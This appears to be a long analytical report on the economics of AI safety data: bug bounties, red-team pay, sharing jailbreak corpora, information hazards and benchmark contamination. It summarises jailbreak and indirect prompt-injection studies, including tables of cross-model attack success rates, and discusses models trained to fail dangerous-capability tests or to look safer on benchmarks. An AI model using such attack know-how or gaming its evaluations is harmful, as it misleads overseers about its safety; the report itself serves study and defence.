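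Confidentiality clauses matter more in practice than who owns the report. A firm that owns its report still can't sell it to a second developer if it has promised the first one secrecy, but it can apply the experience to its next job. Such firms can stay in business without a market for their findings because they mostly sell skilled labour to one client after another.

Bounty terms are easier to check. Anyone who reports a flaw under Anthropic's security bounty grants the company full rights to use the report to fix flaws, and to share it with third parties where necessary. Testers must not tell anyone else about the flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. They can still report similar flaws to other companies, so a tester could be paid twice for the same idea if two companies made the same mistake. Those terms do not cover jailbreaks, the flaws most likely to carry over from one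 developer's model to another's.

### An experiment on paying for novelty

A developer wants a red team to find many different flaws, but testers tend to converge on attacks they already know. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) tested whether paying for novelty helps. The study recruited 521 people in April 2025 and another 554 in July through Prolific, an online panel. The draft is unfinished, however, and elsewhere gives the number of participants only as "over 200".

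Each participant held three chats with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and tried to make it write harassing messages. Software scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and also scored how much its meaning differed from that of every earlier reply.

The control group's bonus depended only on the harassment score. The novelty group's bonus was also multiplied by the novelty score, which ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment and from 1 to 2 in the second. If the full bonus is £1, a reply that scores 0.8 for harassment and falls halfway up the novelty scale earns 80p in the control group. In the novelty group, it earns 40p in the first experiment and £1.20 in the second.

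The two pay scales separate the effect of the goal of finding something new from the effect of the pay. For equally harassing replies, participants with that goal could earn at most as much as the control group in the first experiment, and at least as much in the second.

The main measure was harassment multiplied by novelty, averaged over each participant's best replies. The researchers predicted that the novelty group would score higher, but in both experiments it appeared to score lower. Its replies were only slightly more novel and were significantly less harassing. Tests for a lower average gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.037, where a p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the payment made no difference. But the researchers ran these tests in the direction opposite to their prediction. A test that allowed for a gap in either direction would roughly double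 the p-values, to 0.05 and 0.07, so the evidence that paying for novelty lowers scores is fairly weak.

In the first experiment, the novelty group produced more novel harassment per euro of bonus than the other group, partly because the formula paid it less for the same replies. In the second, its pay was higher and it produced less per euro. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments, so higher pay did not seem to increase effort.

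Paying for novelty might work better with a minimum standard. When Rehse and colleagues counted only replies above a minimum harassment score, the novelty group's replies were more novel at every threshold they tried, and the group's combined score was also higher at some thresholds. Bounties already work somewhat like this. 0DIN, for example, first checks that a flaw is real and then requires it to be original. However, the experiment used untrained people and a weak model, so it provides little evidence about what experts would do when attacking a frontier system.

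### The older market for software flaws

The closest precedent is the market for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program or break into a device. Software companies pay bounties for these flaws so they can fix them. Brokers also buy them, and some resell them to governments that want to break into phones and computers. These governments need the flaws to stay secret and unfixed.

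Buyers who want security flaws for attacks have often paid far more than buyers who want to fix them. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Bounties for phone flaws have since caught up. In October 2025 Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses. Bounties for flaws in AI products remain much lower. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security bounty now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Around 2024, Techopedia reported that the programme had paid for 112 flaws at an average of $503.76 each, about $56,000 in total.

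A jailbreak for a model that runs on the developer's servers is probably less attractive to a broker than a flaw in a phone. The developer can change its safeguards for every user at once, while phone owners may take months to install an update. A jailbreak for a model that anyone can download lasts longer, but many such models are easy to jailbreak anyway.

Bounties look cheap for the buyer. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found that over about three years Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or about $3,000 each. They estimated that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring experts to look for flaws.

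Such figures count only the sponsor's payouts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) distinguishes a bounty's price from the cost of producing a confirmed finding. Testers who find nothing bear their own costs, and the sponsor must also pay staff to check the reports.

Checking bug reports takes more work now because AI can write a plausible one in seconds. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes large technology companies struggling to pick out real flaws from large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. GitHub, which hosts software projects, responded by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

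This is a new form of the lemons problem. The buyer can still tell good reports from bad by testing them, so it does not have to offer an average price, but bad reports increase the work needed to find each good one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* predicts that sponsors will increasingly pay for well-documented reports that save them work. OpenAI now offers a bonus for high-quality reports, and Anthropic's security terms require a working demonstration. Private schemes screen out more bad reports, but they also exclude good testers who have no record yet.

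### Findings that nobody pays for

Developers' own bounties largely just buy flaws for one developer to fix, but 0DIN's customers include companies that only use the affected models. The published terms treat partial successes, negative results and duplicates quite differently.

Partial successes sometimes earn money. In its biology programme, OpenAI may give smaller awards for attacks that fall short of a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest with eight levels in which four teams shared $55,000. Only one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Another team's method was borderline, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

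OpenAI's public safety bounty is stricter, and pays for a method of hijacking an agent only if it works at least half the time. The 2026 essay objects that an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to check, but it also gives testers little reason to write up a dangerous attack that works only occasionally.

Bug bounties reward negative results least. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard. The reward was for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. At $50 an hour, this work would have cost more than $150,000.

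Those failed attempts are evidence that the safeguard was hard to break. An insurer or business customer would want to know how many people tried, how skilled they were and how close they came. A red-team firm on a fixed fee gets paid even when it finds nothing, but the client decides whether to share the result. Clients have good reason to publicise favourable results and withhold bad ones, so outsiders cannot assume that published results are typical.

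Bounties generally do not reward a second report of a known flaw, as *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) notes. Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person whose report it can reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. These rules suit a buyer who only wants to fix the flaw, but duplicates also contain information. If five people find a flaw in a week, attackers will probably find it soon.

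0DIN pays for some duplicates. For a low-severity flaw, the first tester gets the full bounty, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth, so 0DIN spends $850 on a flaw with a $500 bounty. For a more serious flaw, testers who report it within seven days of the first report split a single bounty. These payments reassure testers who fear that 0DIN will call a finding a duplicate to avoid paying for it.

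Bug bounties and red-team contracts almost never cover ordinary incident records. Google's AI bounty and Anthropic's security bounty both exclude hallucinations, in which a model states something false as fact. If a chatbot from either company misled a customer about fares, as Air Canada's chatbot did, the customer could not sell the conversation record to the developer through these bounties, even though an insurer might find it useful.

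## If copying the data costs nothing, why do companies still not share it?

A bug bounty usually ends with one developer fixing one flaw. The bug report might help other developers too, and sending them copies would cost almost nothing. They seldom receive it, partly because somebody had to pay for the work that produced it.

### The efficient price is zero

In the 1962 paper that described the information paradox, Arrow also identified a problem with pricing information. Once information exists, any price above the cost of sending it turns away some people who could have used it. Because that cost is close to zero, the efficient price is too, but at that price the producer can't recover the cost of producing the information.

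Suppose a testing firm spends $100,000 on a set of jailbreaks and sells copies for $20,000. A university lab that would get only $5,000 of value from the set will not buy it, and that value is lost. If the firm gives copies away, the lab gets one, but the firm loses its $100,000 and will not make a second set. Arrow concluded that the more successfully inventors charge for their inventions, the less other people use them.

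The conflict is milder for information that nobody set out to produce. Arrow noted that useful observations also arise as a by-product of ordinary business. An airline learns how its chatbot can mislead passengers by running it, though someone still has to write up the incident and store the record. But few jailbreak datasets or dangerous-capability evaluations would exist unless someone paid skilled people to make them.

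Arrow thought that governments, or other bodies that do not have to make a profit, should pay for research. Companies that want the same information could also pay for it together.

### Public goods and clubs

A public good is nonrival, and its provider cannot keep anyone from using it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good a society should produce. A loaf of bread feeds one household, so each household can compare the price with its own benefit. A nonrival good benefits all its users at once, so their benefits add up. Supply should therefore grow until the users' combined benefit from one more unit equals its cost:

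b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Here b₁ is the most that the first user would pay for one more unit, b₂ is the most the second would pay, and c is what the unit costs to make. For example, another 100 attack prompts might cost $100,000 and be worth $20,000 to each of six developers. The combined benefit is $120,000, so someone should make them. But no developer would pay the full cost alone, and each would prefer to free ride on the others. Asking developers what the prompts are worth may not help, because a developer that expects to pay according to its answer has a reason to understate the value.

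James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs covers goods that a group can withhold from outsiders, such as a swimming club's pool. The members have to decide how big a pool to build and how many people to admit. Each new member lowers everyone else's fee but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people when the extra crowding would outweigh the savings for existing members. *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of the theory, explains that Buchanan saw clubs as a way to let each person pay exactly what they wanted to pay for a shared good.

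Developers could form a club to share safety data because they can withhold the data from outsiders. A swimming club has reason to limit its membership because each new member makes the pool more crowded. Data is nonrival, so it does not get crowded, but a data club would still have reason to limit its membership because a new member may be a competitor that uses the data to catch up, or may let it leak. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange some safety information, is roughly a club of this kind.

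### Six developers and one corpus

Suppose six developers each value a jailbreak corpus at $2 million, and it costs $5 million to make. The corpus is worth $12 million to them in total, but a developer that made it only for its own use would lose $3 million. If all six split the cost equally, each would pay about $0.83 million, for a net gain of about $1.17 million.

Now suppose that one developer makes the corpus and sells copies to its rivals. Each rival it serves catches up a little, which costs the maker $0.5 million of its lead. The maker gets $2 million of use from the corpus, so it has to recover the other $3 million from its buyers, plus $0.5 million for each of them. With n buyers, the lowest price it can accept, in millions of dollars, is:

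price = 0.5 + 3/n

| Number of buyers | Lowest price the maker can accept | Gain to each buyer at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.1 million | $0.9 million |
| 4 | $1.25 million | $0.75 million |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2 | $2 million | Nothing |
| 1 | $3.5 million | No sale, because the corpus is worth only $2 million to the buyer |

The maker will want its rivals to commit to buying the corpus before spending $5 million to make it. A rival would gain $0.9 million by committing, but it may gain more by waiting. Once the corpus exists, the maker has already spent the money and will profit from selling another copy at any price above $0.5 million, so the rival can then offer $0.6 million.

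All five rivals can reason this way. If they all wait and then pay $0.6 million each, the maker collects $3 million and loses $2.5 million of its lead. The data is also worth $2 million to the maker for its own use but cost $5 million to make, so the maker ends up $2.5 million worse off than if it had done nothing. A developer that foresees this will not make the data. It could announce that it will never sell cheaply later, but its rivals would have to believe that it would turn down a profitable sale.

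Resale can also leave the maker with a loss. One buyer might pay $1.1 million and then sell copies to the other four for $0.6 million each. Even if each resale reduces the value of that buyer's own lead by $0.5 million, the buyer still makes $0.1 million a copy. The maker has only one paying customer but has lost its lead over all five rivals, so it is $4.4 million worse off than if it had never made the corpus. A contract can forbid resale, but it would be hard to enforce if the buyer reworded the prompts.

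Splitting the bill in advance works better, because all six developers get the corpus at the same time and nobody is left to buy a resold copy. But they would have to agree before anyone knew what the testers would find. Developers test their own models anyway, so they already have a lot of useful data they could swap.

### Two models of swapping security information

Economists studied information swaps between companies in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to tell each other about computer break-ins. Two models from that period give different answers on whether sharing leads companies to spend less on their own security.

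Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each protect a set of data. A break-in costs the first firm L. The probability of one, P, falls as the firm spends more on security (x₁). It also falls as the second firm spends more (x₂) and shares a larger fraction of what it learns (θ₂). The first firm chooses x₁ to minimise its total expected cost:

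P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L + x₁

A firm stops spending on safety when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. If another firm's findings have already removed some of the risk, the first firm reaches that point sooner.

In the simplest version of the model, shared findings replace a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. Suppose two firms would each spend $9 million alone. If a rule makes each share half of what it learns, each spends $6 million and receives findings worth $3 million from the other. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

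In other versions, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm cuts its security spending so far that the probability of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk.

Without a rule requiring both firms to share, the sharing stops. If the first firm stops sharing, the second must spend $9 million again. The second firm still passes on half of what it learns, which is now worth $4.5 million to the first firm, so the first firm can cut its spending from $6 million to $4.5 million. The second firm gets nothing in return and has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms that are free to choose will share nothing. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of those who answered the question said their company notified nobody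 after a security incident.

Compulsory sharing would solve only part of the problem, because each firm would still ignore how its security spending benefits the other, and together they would spend too little. The paper suggests charging each member of a sharing group for the losses that the other members suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. That would be difficult for AI because many incident records omit the size of the loss.

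*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers and competition by modelling two firms that sell similar products. The firms decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing is risky because a leak could drive a firm's customers away. But sharing also reassures the other firm's customers, who know their supplier is learning from a competitor's experience.

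In this model, a firm can profit, up to a point, from helping its rival win customers. The rival responds to higher demand by raising its price, which allows the first firm to raise its own, so part of the firms' benefit comes from customers paying more. When one firm shares more or spends more on security, the other gains from doing the same, so sharing and spending reinforce each other. The model predicts more sharing between larger firms and between firms whose products are close substitutes, because close competitors gain most from easing price competition.

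These assumptions separate the two models:

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Do the firms compete for customers? | No | Yes, on price |
| How does sharing help the other firm? | It makes a break-in less likely | It attracts customers and makes security cheaper |
| Can sharing hurt the firm that shares? | Only because the other firm then spends less | Yes, if the information leaks |
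| What happens to security spending? | It falls or stays the same | It rises along with sharing |
| How much do firms share by choice? | Nothing | Some, but never everything |

The second model's hopeful result holds only if the exchange reassures customers. If it puts them off, neither firm shares anything. The result also requires that a firm's security spending does not take too many customers from its rival.

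Neither paper tests its model against data on real firms, so it is hard to say which better describes AI developers. A developer's incentive to share depends heavily on how customers react to a failure elsewhere. If a serious incident at one developer makes businesses wary of AI in general, every developer has a reason to help prevent the next one, but if those businesses just switch to a competitor, the competitor gains. Gordon and colleagues leave switching out of their model to keep it simple, but note that it would give firms another reason not to share. Customers also rarely know which developers exchange jailbreaks, so the reassurance in the second model may be weak.

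### Why firms hoard data

Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that firms may hoard data, even when they could sell it, because they fear "creative destruction", in which a competitor's better product drives out their own. Society then loses the benefit of many firms using the same data at once. An earlier version of the paper (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Software trained on images from every hospital could save more lives than software trained on images from one, but a single hospital may not earn enough from selling its images to make broad sharing worthwhile.

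Even when AI developers work together, they may receive only part of the resulting data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Gray Swan's platform in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 frontier models. Each developer that helped run the contest received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not those on its rivals' closed models. Only the British and American government AI institutes received everything. Concern about leaks may explain this rule just as well as competition does.

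Some safety-relevant data is easier for companies to keep private. Jones and Tonetti distinguish ideas, which are instructions for making something, from data, which is an input. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but a company can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it. A jailbreak tactic is more like an idea, because a tester can remember it, while a log of a million conversations is data and will probably stay inside the company.

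The paper's solution is to let consumers own the data they generate. In its numerical examples, consumers sell to many firms and the result is close to the best possible. Chatbot users could similarly sell records of failed conversations to insurers. But one conversation is worth little by itself, and the user often can't tell which version of the model produced it. Selling to everyone would also be dangerous if the conversation contained a working jailbreak.

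How much society loses from hoarding depends on how useful one firm's data is to another. Jones and Tonetti represent this with a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

useful data = α × own data + (1 − α) × data from other firms

Suppose a developer has 100 records and its rivals have 500. If α is 0.5, access to the rivals' records increases its useful data from 50 to 300. If α is 0.9, its useful data increases only from 90 to 140.

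### How often attacks carry over between models

A firm can roughly judge how useful other firms' jailbreak data is by how often an attack that works on one model also works on another. Measurements from 2026 vary enormously. *ICON* (2026) took prompts that had succeeded on one model and tried them unchanged on others. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a small open-weight model from Alibaba, then tried them on other companies' models.

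| Source | Attacks developed on | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92.3% |
| *ICON* | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | 67.9% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 | 43.9% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 | 41.2% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
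| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

Attacks on models that accept images did much worse. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that its method succeeded on 26% of test requests to GPT-5, but that 24% succeeded with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 20% with the attack and 30% without it. A success rate means little without such a baseline. The table gives raw rates, so some of its successes may be requests the model would have answered anyway. The models are also older than today's leading ones.

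Attacks also carried over between older models at high rates. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which attacks developed on two early open-weight models succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. The paper examines whether defenders could use carry-over too, by having small models screen prompts before they reach a large one.

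Similarity between models explains some of the variation in how well attacks carry over. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models. Attacks never carried over badly between very similar models, though they also carried over well between some dissimilar ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier Gray Swan contest with 22 models, also found that attacks carried over well between models from the same developer. These cases are the least useful for trade because the developer already has the data.

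In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. A developer with a robust model therefore has the most useful attacks to offer and probably the least to gain from its rivals' attacks. It would have little reason to trade evenly, so developers of weaker models might have to pay for its attacks.

Whether the six developers' deal works could depend on the carry-over rate, the share of attacks that also work on a buyer's model. Suppose the corpus's value to a buyer is proportional to this rate. At 40%, the corpus is worth only $0.8 million to each buyer, but the maker needs $1.1 million from each of the five, so the rate would have to be at least 55%. If the maker's loss from giving up its lead shrinks in the same proportion, which seems likely, 40% is just enough. The *ICON* rates are above both thresholds, while the *JailBound* rates for closed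 models are below both.

Tests that replay an attack word for word may understate what a developer could learn from it, because the developer's engineers could adapt the tactic to their own model. Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But they warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made strategies seem to transfer between models more often than they do.

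The contest's organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. They shared the other attacks only privately, so they probably chose these 95 because publishing them posed little danger to closed models. The 95 therefore do not show that attacks on Qwen rarely work on closed models.

### What differing definitions cost

Even when attacks carry over, two developers may not be able to combine their records, because they count success differently. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, for example, attacks that hid instructions in material an AI agent would read had an average success rate of 27.1%. In the 2026 contest, the rates for the same general type of attack ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

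The 2025 and 2026 results don't show that AI agents became much safer, because the contests measured different things. In 2026, an attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply to count as a success. The 2025 contest divided successes by user sessions, while the 2026 contest divided them by attempts. The choice of denominator alone can change a result fourfold. In 2026, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging.

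The problem extends beyond these contests. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, found that tests of jailbreaks and defences often lack standard benchmarks and repeatable procedures. For many tests, the only reported result is a success rate, but an attack with a high rate may fail when repeated. Incident databases are also inconsistent, because some count near misses and others do not.

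A buyer can retest and relabel the data, but the expense reduces what the data is worth to it. If each buyer of the $5 million corpus had to spend $0.5 million on this, the corpus would be worth $1.5 million to each of them instead of $2 million. The maker would then need at least three buyers to cover its costs, instead of two. A common format would save every buyer that money, but each developer could use the format without helping to pay for its creation.

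## Which records lose value or do harm when they spread?

Jailbreaks and test questions often become less useful as they spread, and some also help attackers. A common format would make safety data easier to exchange, but the argument for exchange assumes that a record stays as useful after it spreads.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data that creates this risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, is a data hazard. A general idea is an idea hazard if a capable person could work out the details. Singling out well-known facts can also create an attention hazard, because attackers have many options and do not know which are worth trying.

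A collection of working jailbreaks is a data hazard, and so is the answer key to a test on a dangerous laboratory method. A sentence that names the trick behind the jailbreaks is an idea hazard. A table of success rates can create an attention hazard if it shows attackers which model is weakest on which subject. Removing the prompts from a report therefore removes only some of the risk.

Bostrom does not estimate how often information does harm, or weigh the harm against the benefits. A holder who wants to keep a record secret because it could do harm still has to explain what an attacker would gain from it, which is sometimes very little. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Hiding any one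 of those techniques would have protected nobody, though a list of the combinations that work would still save an attacker time.

Many record holders choose something between publication and secrecy. OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, requires testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access controls to each tool's risk.

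### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, restricts access to its tests. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built its virology test. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

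Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. A high score shows skill at troubleshooting, not the ability to make a weapon. The test covers methods that laboratories use every day, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

Access goes mainly to organisations that build or assess models. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 as saying that the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio has also licensed tests to several frontier developers, but they don't name the developers or give the prices.

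SecureBio runs private tests on developers' models without giving developers the answers or any marking information. It reports only overall scores, so a developer cannot find out which tasks its model failed and train for them. It also bars developers from training on any part of a test. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest.

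These terms avoid part of Arrow's paradox. A developer that has seen the questions still needs SecureBio to grade its model's answers, so it has a reason to pay.

The answer key is probably less dangerous now than when SecureBio compiled it. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5's score on the test as 48%, so the model can already give users about half the answers, unless its safeguards block them. The key would add the other half and show which of the model's answers are correct.

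Restricted access also makes scores harder to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions instead of 322, and tests its model on only the 107 that need no image. Someone who cannot see either version cannot tell how much the difference matters.

### How test questions get into training data

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, which can include published tests and discussions of them. Filters that search for exact wording miss paraphrases and translations. A developer could also train on a test deliberately.

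In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how such exposure affects a score. The experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model could not work it out. For each of two open-weight models and two programming languages, Singh trained one version on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the other half, then compared the two versions on the same tasks.

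Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The gains were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper restructuring. The owner of a leaked test therefore cannot repair it just by rewording the questions. The effect may differ in size on real tests, because each answer appeared 64 times in the training data and skill did not help with the tasks.

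*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one version of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six published tests. The version trained on the tests averaged 53.3% on them, against 42.5% for the other. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples produced 61.2%. Including the tests therefore gave more than half the improvement of the larger training set with about a hundredth of the data.

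Contamination seems to matter less for ranking models than for judging a single one. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models from 2024 or earlier on original and reworded questions from four well-known tests. No model moved more than three places in the ranking. But when researchers deliberately trained models on the original questions, their scores rose by about 19 percentage points.

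Safety decisions often depend on a model's absolute score. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an inflated score can change the result even if every other model's score is equally inflated.

The direction of the error depends on what the test rewards. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer gains nothing from that, but could instead train the model to fail or refuse those particular questions. On a test of safe behaviour, training on the questions makes a model look safer than it is, and the high score is good publicity for the developer.

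### Three defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is a canary string, a unique marker that the owner adds to the test. Developers can filter any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on the test. But the marker works only if someone looks for it, and people who repost questions may leave it out.

Private questions are harder to leak by accident, but testing a hosted model still means sending them to the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the developer may log them there, so a single test could contaminate later ones. Running the test where the developer cannot read the questions would avoid this, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of this approach in August.

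Owners can also replace questions regularly, which limits the damage from any one leak but requires a constant supply of new questions. SecureBio needed more than 500 drafts to get 322 usable questions. At that rate, replacing a tenth of its virology test would take about 50 new drafts, plus the reviewers' time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions by specialists are less likely to leak than easy ones. A partly contaminated test therefore depends on a few difficult questions, which are probably the most expensive to replace.

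### AILuminate's hidden prompts

A developer that writes its own secret test can be accused of making it easy. A neutral organisation can hold the questions instead. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, does this for AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots resist requests for harmful content in 12 categories.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of MLCommons' benchmark. MLCommons bought prompts from three main suppliers, whose contracts bar them from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. It then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for official grading. It also holds prompts in reserve to replace official ones.

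At launch, MLCommons published a tenth of the practice set and offered the rest on request. It now describes the whole set as public. The hidden prompts come from the same pool as the practice prompts, so outsiders can judge the quality of the hidden ones from those they can see.

MLCommons also conceals which AI models grade the answers. A developer that knew could use the same models to filter its chatbot's replies, and the chatbot could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The rules discourage developers from raising a score without a matching improvement in safety, for example by teaching a chatbot to refuse the test's topics. Breaking the rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban.

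MLCommons (2026) reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, against a median of 5 among the 26 benchmarks compared. The scores come from BenchRisk, a rating scheme that MLCommons calls independent. But an appendix to the AILuminate paper looks like an early version of BenchRisk, so AILuminate's designers probably knew what would score well.

Even the AILuminate benchmark will lose value as its prompts stop distinguishing between models, so MLCommons is building a system to track and replace those prompts. MLCommons also has agreements with developers that let it send their models thousands of harmful-looking prompts without triggering abuse detection. An unknown academic group would struggle to get such agreements.

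MLCommons is neutral in that no single developer controls it, but companies sit on its board, and employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the paper. Companies that sponsored the work could also choose to have their systems included in the first published results. A rival outside the group has to trust MLCommons to keep the official prompts away from its members' developers.

### How long attacks keep working

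CybersecAsia reports that after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic updated its filter and said the new version blocked the attack more than 99% of the time. A second copy of that jailbreak would be worth almost nothing to Anthropic.

There is little data on how long individual jailbreaks last, but published attacks tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model. Some small models resisted only because they could not follow the attack's complicated instructions. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares two models released six months apart. A known public attack broke the older one in about ten minutes, while breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, though the speaker calls attack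 time a rough measure.

Old attacks also become less useful for training defences. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on new prompts that it had labelled itself cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that produced very few false alarms. A developer may therefore benefit more from a steady supply of recent prompts than from a large archive, which helps explain why 0DIN sells its findings by subscription.

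Attackers also have reason to care how old a jailbreak is, because the developer may fix the flaw once the jailbreak is published. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreaks across online communities and found that they reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or the chat service Discord. Some Discord users asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

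This reasoning fails for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

Software companies face the same problem when customers are slow to install updates. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, warn that attackers can learn from the update where the flaw was. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier findings that attacks increase in the short run after a flaw becomes public and again after a fix comes out. In one group of exploited flaws it examines, the first evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after publication. Waiting for a fix before publishing is therefore much safer for a hosted model than for one that people have downloaded.

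### The case for openness

Keeping a test secret guards against cheating, but it also shields the test's owner from criticism. Truong and colleagues warn that a company may shape its private benchmark to favour clients who also pay it for advice. SecureBio accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, but it discloses these payments and refuses any that depend on the result.

The research group Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests that developers describe in their reports. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that outsiders could clearly interpret the results of only these tests, usually because they could look at example questions. For the others, the developers gave too little information for outsiders to tell what a good or bad result meant.

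Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They cite the SAT, the American college admissions exam. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

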